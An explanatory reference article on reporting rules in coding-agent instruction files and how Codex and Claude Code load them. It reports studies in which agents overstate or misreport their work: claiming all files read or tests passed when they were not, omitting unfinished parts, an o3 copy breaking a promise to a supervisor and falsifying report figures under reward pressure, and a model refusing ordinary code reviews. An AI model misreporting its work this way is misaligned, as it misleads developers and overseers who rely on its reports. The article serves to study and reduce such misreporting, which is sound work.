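# Reporting rules for coding agents in AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and other project instruction files

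## What instruction files and reporting rules are

An instruction file is a text file in a software project that a coding agent reads as standing guidance. A coding agent is an AI model run in a program that lets it read files, edit code and execute commands over many steps. The two best-known instruction files are AGENTS.md, which many different agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic introduced for its agent, Claude Code. Both use Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. Much of their content covers how to build the code, where things are in it and which style to use. Many files also contain reporting rules, which set out what an agent must establish before it reports or must state in the report. A typical reporting rule requires the agent to run the project's tests before it calls a task finished.

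Some common software terms come up constantly with these files. A repository is like a project's folder, according to the glossary of the code-hosting site GitHub, and it also stores every file's revision history. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and checks that the result is as expected. A diff shows, line by line, what a change added and removed. A commit is a saved change, stored with its author, its time and a short message describing it. A pull request is a proposed change, submitted with a written description, that the project's collaborators review and accept or reject.

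### From request to final report

Suppose an online shop's software has one failing test. The test checks that a discount code still works on the day it expires, but the software rejects it. A developer opens a coding agent in the repository and types "fix the failing discount test".

The harness, which is the program around the model that supplies its tools and standing instructions, places other text before that sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, puts there: a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions from the developer's own settings, further standing instructions gathered from several sources, and a note of the current folder and command shell. Codex adds AGENTS.md at this stage. It reads the file before doing any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code likewise loads CLAUDE.md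 at the start of every session.

The model then produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. For a request to fix failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a plausible sequence: run the tests to see what fails, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The shop's agent might need six or seven tool calls for this, though a long task can take hundreds.

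The loop ends when the model writes a final report instead of requesting another tool. In the shop, this message might read "Fixed the expiry check. All tests pass." Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the developer's machine, but every turn still ends with a message, after which control returns to the user. Nothing in the loop he describes compares the message with the output of the commands, so the model can write "All tests pass" even if the second test run failed or never took place.

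The developer can also look at the diff, which shows what changed, and at the file on their machine where Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result. A UT Austin course on coding agents polls its students on whether, when an agent reports that a change is complete, they would first inspect the last sentence of its response or the diff together with the verification output.

In practice many people start with the sentence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, argue that the agent's report often becomes the primary account of what happened, because developers rarely follow each action and because agents that resume the work later depend on records of what came before. One of their cases shows why the diff alone may not help either. A user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added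 calls to a routine that creates the tables, and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. It turned out that the routine threw away every database command it received, because each one began with a comment. The edit was real and would have shown up in any diff, but the claim that it solved the problem was false. ("Claim" is Yang and colleagues' word for a checkable statement within a report, and a useful one, since a single report can contain several claims and get only one of them wrong.)

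### Rules about the code and rules about the report

The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents, after the file that introduces a project to human readers. The format has no required fields, and developers can use any headings, so it doesn't separate reporting rules from other instructions. The two often appear within a few lines of each other.

The site's own sample files contain both kinds of rule. The code style section includes "Single quotes, no semicolons", which is a rule about the code. A reviewer can check it by reading the diff, whatever the agent wrote in its final message. The pull request instructions require the agent to run `pnpm lint`, which scans code for style errors and likely mistakes, and `pnpm test` before committing. This rule governs what the agent has to find out before it hands the work over. A reviewer can't tell from the diff whether the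 agent followed it, because the code looks the same either way.

Only some rules about tests are rules about the code. The same sample file has an instruction to add or update tests for any code the agent changes, which is a rule about the code because those tests appear in the diff. An instruction to run the tests is different because the diff doesn't show whether the agent ran them.

Many of these instructions don't cover what the agent reports. The sample above applies at commit time, and one of OpenAI's samples requires `npm test` after any change to a JavaScript file. An agent that runs the tests, gets two failures and writes "done" has still followed OpenAI's instruction as written. A verification rule is a reporting rule that requires a named check, usually tests, before the agent says the work is done. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that an AGENTS.md cover "What done means and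 how to verify work", and also suggests putting a "Done when" condition in individual requests. A condition in a request applies only to that task, while a line in the file applies to every task in the repository, even when the developer forgets to mention tests.

Anthropic advises developers to name the specific check, writing "Run npm test before committing" rather than "Test your changes", because instructions should be concrete enough to verify. Under the vaguer version, an agent could try one input by hand, and it would be hard to say that it had broken the rule.

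A disclosure rule is a reporting rule that requires the agent to state what it skipped, assumed, could not check or changed beyond the task. It requires no extra work on the code. A project might want one alongside a verification rule because it covers cases the verification rule does not. Suppose the shop's tests need a database the agent cannot reach. The verification rule forbids the agent to call the task done, but doesn't specify what it should write instead. A disclosure rule requires the agent to report that the tests did not run, and why. Or suppose the tests pass, but the agent also rewrote a date function that the shipping code uses. This satisfies the verification rule, but the developer won't learn that the change could affect shipping unless another rule requires the agent to report it.

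Disclosure on its own is weak in a different way. An agent that checks nothing, and admits as much, complies with it perfectly.

### A sample block of reporting rules

The block below was written for this reference and comes from no project. It puts both sorts of reporting rule into six lines, as they might stand in the shop's AGENTS.md:

```md
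## Before you report a task as done
1. Run `npm test` before you say the task is done.
2. Give the result: how many tests passed and how many failed.
3. List every step you skipped or could not complete, and why.
4. List every assumption you made that nobody confirmed.
5. Name every file you changed outside the task.
6. Where a list is empty, write "none".
```

Line 1 is the verification rule. Line 2 requires the agent to report the result, so running the tests and ignoring two failures no longer counts as compliance. Neither line requires the tests to pass, though a project could add that requirement. Without it, an agent that gets stuck can still comply by saying so. Lines 3 to 5 are disclosure rules.

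Line 6 removes an ambiguity. If a report has no list of skipped steps, the reader cannot tell whether the agent skipped nothing or never considered whether it had. If the agent writes "none", a reader can check that claim against the record and may find it false.

An invented report that follows the block might read:

> A discount code now works until the end of its expiry date. I ran `npm test`, and 214 tests passed and none failed. I skipped no steps. I assumed that the expiry date follows the shop's time zone, not the customer's. The only file I changed outside the task was `shipping/dates.js`, which uses the same date comparison.

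This report is more than six times as long as "Fixed the expiry check. All tests pass." But the developer learns from it that a decision about time zones was made by accident and that a shipping file now needs checking. An agent can still fill in all five items and get some of them wrong, because the instruction block is text that the model reads, and Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration".

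### How common the files are

The best count comes from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of popular and active projects on GitHub. It covers the 22,854 public repositories that GitHub's search returned for 16 October 2026 with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks or marks of appreciation, a rough measure of popularity), new work within the preceding 90 days, and one of thirteen programming languages. It excludes copies of other repositories and archived ones. Of these repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had at least one file named exactly AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. Where both exist, one usually just points to the other.

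Adoption rises with popularity. It is 23.2% among repositories with 1,000 to 5,000 stars, 37.0% among those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 59.6% among the 89 repositories with more than 100,000. Adoption also varies by language. Among TypeScript projects, 40.8% have a file, compared with 13.0% of C projects.

These figures are for well-known projects, and the share is lower in a broader population. In *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan searched 165,281 repositories in July 2026. Repositories had to be at least a year old and have at least 300 commits and some recent activity, but there was no minimum number of stars. About 15% of them (24,836) had such files, even though the search covered every folder and included the file formats of several other agents. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the number of files was still growing quickly in the first half of 2026.

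Zarzycki also found that the median project has 818 words of instructions and that a tenth of projects have more than 3,000. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, split the texts into 341,852 statements, each expressing one claim or instruction. Language models then classified every statement by function and subject. The main estimates come from a sample that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reclassified. By this classification, 98.2% of the projects with a file have at least one rule in it. Rules govern the code and related material in 88.7% of these projects, the workflow in 85.4%, and the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%. Reporting rules have no category of their own and would mostly fall under workflow and behaviour. The nearest specific subject, verification before declaring work done, appears in about half of the projects.

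Figures for specific subjects should be read with caution. Only Zarzycki himself reviewed the coding. He drew 100 statements but stopped after 60 because the work took longer than planned. He assigned each statement to one of the scheme's 57 subjects before seeing the models' answers, and he and the models chose the same subject only 32–37% of the time. They agreed in 82–83% of cases on the easier question of whether a statement is a rule or a description, excluding mere references such as lists of commands. The models agreed with one another much more closely than with him, but this might only mean that they interpret statements in similar ways.

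The low figure may overstate the problem. When a model described each statement's subject in its own words, Zarzycki accepted 57 of the 60 descriptions, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about which of 57 overlapping categories a statement belongs to. For example, "run the tests before you finish" could reasonably go under testing or under the agent's workflow. Still, accepting an answer after reading it is a weaker test than reaching it independently, and any percentage for a single subject is best read as approximate.

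The adoption figures do not depend on a model's interpretation, because establishing that a file exists does not require one. However, the census excludes instruction files in subfolders, which large projects often have, and the presence of a file does not show that any agent has read it or worked in the repository.

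## How agents' reports of their own work go wrong

Coding agents often describe their work as more complete or successful than it was. Researchers have measured this problem in several ways, and reporting rules respond to it. The false statement often accompanies real work, as in the case of the missing database tables.

### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account, based on SWE-chat, a collection of session logs that developers chose to make public. They looked for places where a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or had no basis. These examples are reliable because both sides ended up agreeing about the error, but they leave out every false claim that the user believed.

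The researchers compared each disputed claim with the session's record. They classified 339 claims and set aside another 56 because the record did not show what state the work was in. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the record supports. This is broader than an overclaim, which is a statement in a final report that the agent's own record contradicts. For example, an agent that names the cause of a bug without evidence has made an unfaithful claim even if its guess is right.

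The claims fall into four categories and eleven subtypes:

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreported observations (45) | Wrong quantity | 11 | Reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 | Counted a button among seven places that had received a tooltip, though the button had none |
| | Wrong check result | 21 | Reported "All clean" when the style checker's filtered output showed only that it had run |
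| Misattributed evidence (28) | Wrong source | 3 | Said that HTML supplied by the user came from one part of the interface when it came from another |
| | Wrong object | 13 | Edited a list on the settings page and credited the edit to the card the user had asked about |
| | Wrong version | 12 | Said that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success (235) | Overstated completeness | 110 | Said that all changes were in place when other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes |
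| | Overstated handling of conditions | 71 | Raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and promised the full list, but the page's own searches still asked for 100 |
| | Intermediate result taken as proof | 56 | Tested a plugin against a simulated client and said it should start normally; it hung |
| Faulty explanations (42) | Unsupported cause | 25 | Blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it |
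| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 | Said that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, though the user's output contained one |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims fit more than one description. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims, but the method probably overrepresents it. A user who retries a broken feature sees at once that it is still broken, while a wrong file count can go unnoticed for months.

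In one case of overstated success, an agent was working on a pull request from a fork, which is a contributor's own copy of a repository. The agent merged the necessary changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done." The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent checked which branch (a separate line of changes) the pull request followed and pushed again under that branch's name, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork. It then pushed the merge to the fork and confirmed that the pull request contained the new commit and could merge cleanly.

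The merge, the tests and the first push all happened, and only the word "Done" was false. A rule requiring the agent to run the tests would not have prevented the error, because the agent did run them. It needed to look at the pull request after pushing.

Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further user turns. The median was three, and the worst tenth of cases took nine or more. Recorded agent time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6. These figures include finishing the missing work as well as correcting the report, so they don't show how much the false statement alone added. If the agent in the fork case had said that it had not checked the pull request, someone would still have had to redirect the push.

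### How often it happens in real sessions

To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions, since the collection of disputed claims leaves out undisputed reports. They took at most one report from each session and compared 435 reports with the records that preceded them. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

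A report counted in the 37% may have only one bad claim and still be mostly accurate. Reports held nearly six checkable claims each on average in the part of the sample on which the team later tested an automatic detector. The figure also counts unsupported claims along with false ones. It may miss some false claims, because the annotators left a claim unresolved when the evidence was missing. Yang and colleagues present 37.24% as a description of their sample and decline to extend it to the rest of SWE-chat.

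A much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, using a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed poorly supported episodes, leaving 16,118. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of these, or roughly 3,600. It was the third most common complaint, after breaking the developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode can belong to several categories.

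In one of these episodes, a developer asked the agent to verify "task 211" again, item by item, and to confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the whole chain of functions was complete. In the next message, the developer pasted an error showing that adding an extra IP address failed because the database had no column for it. The developer had specifically asked for the check that would have exposed this. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition the developer had set when it visibly had not.

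The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not the share of sessions or reports that contain a false statement. It also leaves out false reports that the developer believed, because Tang and colleagues count a problem only when the developer objects in the log.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of misalignment between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell. This does not by itself show that the problem is getting worse, because a growing share of a shrinking total can still be a falling number. Inaccurate self-reporting is also more common in terminal sessions than in code editor sessions (26.66% against 20.36%), and the terminal sessions mostly come from the later months. When they analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

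The two studies also overlap. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions, and Yang and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' annotations as a starting point for finding disputed claims. Both studies therefore describe developers who were willing to publish their logs, and agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be.

### What happens when an agent reads only some of the files

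After a real session, someone has to work out what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a benchmark called OverclaimBench in which a program can establish most of this. It has five review tasks. Agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), or turn a software team's backlog into a plan (519). The agent finishes each task by writing a short brief.

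An agent has "touched" a file if the output of any command or tool it used includes a line of text that occurs only in that file. A file's name in a directory listing doesn't count, but a search result that shows one such line does. Reading by subagents, which are helper agents the main agent can start, also counts. This standard is generous, since an agent can touch a file of several hundred lines by seeing one of them. The material fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the test, so those agents had room to read all of it.

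Smyth and colleagues tested eight proprietary models, each in its developer's own harness, and four open-weight models, all in Claude Code. Eleven of the twelve models attempted all five tasks 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews and did only the other two tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. In 774 of these (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A language model then read what the agent had delivered and the list of untouched files, and sorted these 774 runs by what the agent had told the user.

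| What happened | Runs | Share of all 1,140 | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| It left files out and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| It left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the 622 runs in the last two rows misleading. These runs make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. The 409 false claims are overclaims, and the 213 silent cases are omissions, meaning gaps in the work that the final report does not mention.

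In an extreme case of overclaiming, Claude Sonnet 5 saw text from one of 240 proofs during a run of the proof review and told the user that it had read all 240 files in full. Omissions are subtler. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the report did not mention the 85 files the agent had not opened. Agents also reported partial work honestly. Claude Opus 5 once told the user which 74 proofs it had read line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its answer.

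The user's prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review, which makes the omissions harder to excuse. The request was in effect a disclosure rule, though it was in the prompt instead of an instruction file. Every run included it, so these results cannot show whether it helped. Testing whether written rules reduce the problem requires separate evidence.

The 409 is the more reliable of the two numbers. None of the tasks requires an agent to read every line, and Smyth and colleagues accept that targeted searching can be legitimate. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether an agent is misleading when it lists the areas it examined but not what it left out. A claim to have read 240 files after opening one is harder to defend. Smyth and colleagues also had the judging model assess each incomplete run eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of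 the runs, and most of the disagreements were between omission and false claim.

Models differed in how they misled as well as how often. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports made false claims. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in another 65.9% it didn't mention that the work was incomplete. Counting only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve models, which seems wrong.

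Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, to see whether the false claims hid anything important. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and those that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%. Users in the last group could at least tell from the admission that someone should look again.

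A further experiment with six of the models compared runs that had to use subagents with runs that could not. Each condition had 600 runs, and subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Among the incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. That is fair for incomplete reviews, but users care about all reviews, and the total number of misleading runs fell from 276 to 183 because more reviews were completed.

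These rates apply to difficult work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by running them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They warn against generalising the rates to all agent tasks, and five tasks would be weak evidence for doing so anyway. However, the generous definition of touching a file lowers the measured rates. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and these never count as overclaims, even if the agent said it had read everything.

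### Small tasks and claims about tests

Results on short tasks look much better. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave agents a small repository and a one-line instruction, then compared what they said with the changes they made and the commands they ran. He tested 14 combinations of model and harness on six scenarios, three times each. Most combinations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. The worst two, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, did so twice each in 12 opportunities.

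Parikh also counted runs in which the final message didn't match the command log. A run counted if the agent claimed that the tests passed when it had run none, executed a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. Parikh gives only the combined count, so we can't tell how many of the seven runs involved invented test results. Such claims may well be rare on tasks this small. Three runs per scenario are also too few to compare the products reliably.

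The low rates here are compatible with the high ones in OverclaimBench. Running one test suite in a small repository takes a single command, whereas reading 240 proofs takes a long time and gives an agent much more to leave out.

### Why agents might overstate their work

Most proposed explanations point to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that reads the result. If the grader cannot distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, an agent can get a good score by writing a convincing report. A candid report may even lower the score by revealing a gap the grader would have missed.

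*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes agents that skip the harder parts of a large task and then write long lists of accomplishments. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". When he asked the agents whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. That suggests the model had the relevant information when it wrote the first report, although he is unsure in what sense it "knew". He blames poor incentives in training on tasks that are hard to check, but calls his account speculative. He bases it mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on harder and less typical tasks than most people give them.

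Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training could have this effect. In one, the grader mistakenly rewards false reports, so the model learns to produce them. In the other, the grader never rewards a false report, because the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it says it did. Since the model always both does the work and reports it, training doesn't teach it which of the two matters. It reports work it hasn't done only later, when a user assigns something long and tedious. Better graders would fix the first problem, but the second would also require harder training tasks, on which an agent sometimes falls short and has to say so.

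Controlled experiments show that rewarding unchecked claims can favour false reports. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which earned a reward without any check, even when the program was buggy. Let *b* be the reward for falsely answering "correct", *r* the reward for a valid counterexample, and *p* the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so training should favour honesty when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models began with *p* = 0.735. If the two rewards are equal, honesty earns that model about 74% as much as the false answer, so *r* must be about 1.36 times *b* for both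 to earn the same on average.

The results largely matched this arithmetic. Across seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with *pr* above *b* ended in habitual bluffing. In six of them, training produced habitual bluffing once the reward for the honest answer was too low. Some runs with *pr* slightly below *b* avoided this, because practice improved the model's honest attempts before bluffing became habitual. Rewarding the honest answer too much caused a different fault. At three times the break-even rate, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov thus show that the reward causes bluffing in small models that judge other people's code, but they did not test models that report on their own long tasks.

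*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a large model, OpenAI's o3. The study used copies saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run, each trained further on invented documents. Some documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others said the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

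The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Højmark and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying figures in regulatory reports. That is closer to a false work report, though still more dramatic than a skipped file. The copies also had no safety training, so we can infer little about released products from these rates.

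According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful, so it trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came after that change and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training might have helped with impossible tasks but not tedious ones, though confirming this would require a comparison model.

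An increase in fabrication during training doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that fabricated citations rose from 4.78% in base models, before the later stages of training, to 56.66% after the final stage. But the study compares training stages without varying the reward, and the rise was broad, whereas the reward explanation had predicted a targeted one. The discussion section says this weakens the causal explanation.

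Not all false reports need a special explanation. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository may have been mistaken about where the pull request was, and many of the other disputed claims look like ordinary errors stated with too much confidence. In the proof review, some models that read a defective step restated it in its familiar, correct form and then certified it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a standard argument and did not check the version it was given. Rewards for apparent success better explain why an agent would open one file and claim to have opened 240, because the evidence against its claim is already in its context.

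The reward explanation is plausible, and experiments support its main steps, but nobody has tested it directly on coding agents' final reports. Tang and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, using a grader that checks the report's claims against the record for only one of them, and see whether their reports differ. Yang and colleagues propose a version of this experiment as future work.

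## How a rule in the file reaches the agent

A reporting rule can affect a final report only if its text is in the model's input when the model writes that report. The harness finds the instruction files and copies their contents into the conversation. Each harness does this differently, and a well-worded rule can be in the repository but missing from the model's input at the end of the task.

### Loading in Codex

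When a session starts, Codex first checks the developer's personal Codex folder, normally `~/.codex`, for instructions that apply to all of their projects. It then works down from the top folder of the repository to the working directory, the folder the developer launched it from. In each folder it uses at most one file. OpenAI gives the order of preference as `AGENTS.override.md`, then `AGENTS.md`, then any other file names the developer has configured.

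Suppose the online shop has one AGENTS.md in its top folder and another in `shipping/`, and a developer launches Codex in `shipping/`. The model's input then runs in this order:

```text
Codex's own instructions and descriptions of its tools
Permissions, and any instructions from the developer's settings
~/.codex/AGENTS.md
AGENTS.md
shipping/AGENTS.md
The current folder and command shell
The developer's request
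Commands, file contents and test output
The final report
```

OpenAI's AGENTS.md page describes the files as one text joined with blank lines, while its *Codex Prompting Guide* describes a separate message for each file, with a heading that names the file's folder. Both describe the same order.

Codex stops searching at the working directory. If the developer launches it from the top folder instead, the rules in `shipping/AGENTS.md` are not in the input at the start. A change to Codex titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)* adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to check for further AGENTS.md files when working in a subfolder. The rules then reach the model only if it checks.

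Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the developer raises the limit. That is roughly 5,000 words of English, far more than the 818 words of instructions in the median project in Zarzycki's census. But a large project with several nested files could reach it. Because Codex loads from the top down, the deepest file would be affected first, even though it is the one meant to take precedence in a conflict.

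Codex gathers the instruction files once per run, so a developer who adds a reporting rule to AGENTS.md during a run has to restart Codex before the rule takes effect.

### Loading in Claude Code

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the working directory and from every folder above it. It joins the files from the top folder down, so the one nearest the working directory comes last. An organisation's centrally managed file and the developer's personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` come before the project's files. Within each folder, CLAUDE.local.md, which a developer keeps out of the shared repository, follows CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends all this text as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the harness's own instructions.

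Claude Code handles subfolders differently from Codex. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent first reads or edits another file there, so the model doesn't have to look for it. For example, if the agent opens `shipping/dates.js` halfway through the discount task, Claude Code loads the shipping team's rules at that point.

Claude Code includes files that load at launch in full if they are 4 MiB or smaller, and skips larger ones. Files that load later have a lower limit, which is 40,000 characters for a model with a context window of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). If a file exceeds that limit, the model receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest. This would leave out a "before you finish" section at the bottom of the file, which seems the natural place for one. Few projects will reach either limit, since Anthropic recommends fewer than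 200 lines per file.

Claude Code also strips HTML comments that stand on their own lines before it loads a file. Maintainers can use these comments to leave notes for colleagues, but a reporting rule written there won't reach the model at launch.

### Long sessions

A rule about quotation marks applies from the first edit, and every line the agent writes afterwards reinforces it by adding another example. A reporting rule gets no such reinforcement because it may apply only once, in the report at the end. By then the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls, and the harness may have replaced much of the conversation with a summary.

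Harnesses summarise long conversations, a process called compaction, because the context window is finite. Claude Code compacts automatically as a session approaches the limit. It then re-reads the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder from disk and puts it back into the conversation, so a reporting rule in that file survives word for word. Anthropic explains that rules from subfolders are part of the message history, so compaction summarises them with everything else. They load again only when the agent next works with a file they cover.

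That is a weakness for rules about the end of a task. Suppose `shipping/CLAUDE.md` requires the report to name every delivery company whose dates the agent tested. The agent edits `shipping/dates.js` early on, which loads the rule. The session then compacts, and the agent works in `discounts/` for another hour before writing its report. Nothing has reloaded the shipping rule, so the model has at most what the summary kept of it. A formatting rule in the same file wouldn't have this problem, because it matters only when the agent edits shipping code, and doing so would reload it.

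Instructions typed into the chat have the same problem. If a developer writes "list anything you skip" at the start of a long session, the request becomes part of the history that compaction summarises. Anthropic advises moving such instructions into CLAUDE.md.

Codex also compacts automatically. Bolin describes a step that replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that holds the model's understanding of the earlier session. He doesn't say whether Codex restores the text of AGENTS.md word for word. A developer can't read the encrypted item to find out whether a reporting rule is still there.

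### Subagents

A subagent works in its own context window and sends back only a summary. The main agent then writes the final report partly from these summaries, without seeing the work they describe.

Most subagents in Claude Code load CLAUDE.md, including custom ones unless their definition turns it off. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents, which handle research and planning, start without it. Anthropic gives speed and cost as the reasons. An Explore subagent searching the code therefore never receives a CLAUDE.md rule that agents must list the files they did not read. If its summary doesn't mention that it opened only a third of the files, the main agent can follow the rule as best it can and still produce an incomplete list.

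Codex also runs subagents in separate threads and combines their results into one response. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that each custom agent has its own standing instructions, but doesn't specify whether the agent also receives AGENTS.md. A project that uses custom agents in either harness can avoid relying on the project instruction file by repeating the disclosure rule in each agent's definition.

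Smyth and colleagues found that incomplete reviews were more often misleading when agents had to use subagents. This is consistent with this kind of loss, though their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

### Which instruction takes precedence

According to the AGENTS.md website, when instructions conflict, the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user in the chat overrides everything. OpenAI likewise treats files nearer the working directory as overriding earlier ones, because they appear later in the prompt. Claude Code also puts the nearest file last, but Anthropic says the model "may pick one arbitrarily" if two instructions contradict each other.

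These are conventions for the model to follow, and both harnesses leave the losing instruction in the text. The exception is `AGENTS.override.md`. If a folder has one, Codex doesn't load that folder's AGENTS.md. A developer who creates an override in the top folder to change one build command also keeps Codex from loading any of the reporting rules in the AGENTS.md beside it.

The nearest-file rule suits instructions about code better than instructions about reports, because each edited file has one nearest AGENTS.md, while a final report may cover changes in several folders. The prompt text in the Codex change is more helpful for reports. It requires the agent to obey every AGENTS.md whose folder contains a file it changed, and deeper files take precedence only where instructions conflict. It is simpler still to keep reporting rules in the top folder and use nested files only for local details,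 such as a different test command.

In the shop example, the top-level AGENTS.md contains the six-line block of reporting rules from earlier, and `shipping/AGENTS.md` has the line "Run `make test-shipping` instead of `npm test`", which resembles one of OpenAI's samples. A developer launches Codex from the top folder and types "Fix the failing discount test. One line at the end is enough." While fixing the test, the agent also changes `shipping/dates.js`.

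The agent needs to run both `npm test`, which applies to the discount code, and `make test-shipping`, which applies to the shipping file. But the second command is in `shipping/AGENTS.md`, which was not in the input at launch. If the model never opens that file, it will run only `npm test`, even though it has followed every rule in its input.

The developer's request for a one-line report overrides the project's instruction to include several lists. It doesn't affect the tests, because wanting a short answer is different from wanting less checking.

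Neither precedence rule determines what the one line should contain. "Fixed" would satisfy the request, and so would "Fixed and both test suites pass, but I also changed `shipping/dates.js`, so check delivery dates." The second is clearly better, because the developer asked for brevity before anyone knew that the shipping code would change. A project could add a seventh line to its block to cover such cases: if the user asks for a short report, mention failed checks and changes outside the task first.

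### When the harness asks for brevity

The harness may already include instructions about length even if the developer gives none. The starter prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has a long section on the final message, whose first item is "Default: be very concise; friendly coding teammate tone." The section also recommends four to six bullet points per list, preferably of one line each. A project rule to list every out-of-scope change conflicts with that recommendation when there are eleven changes, and a rule to write "none" under each empty heading is hard to reconcile with being very concise.

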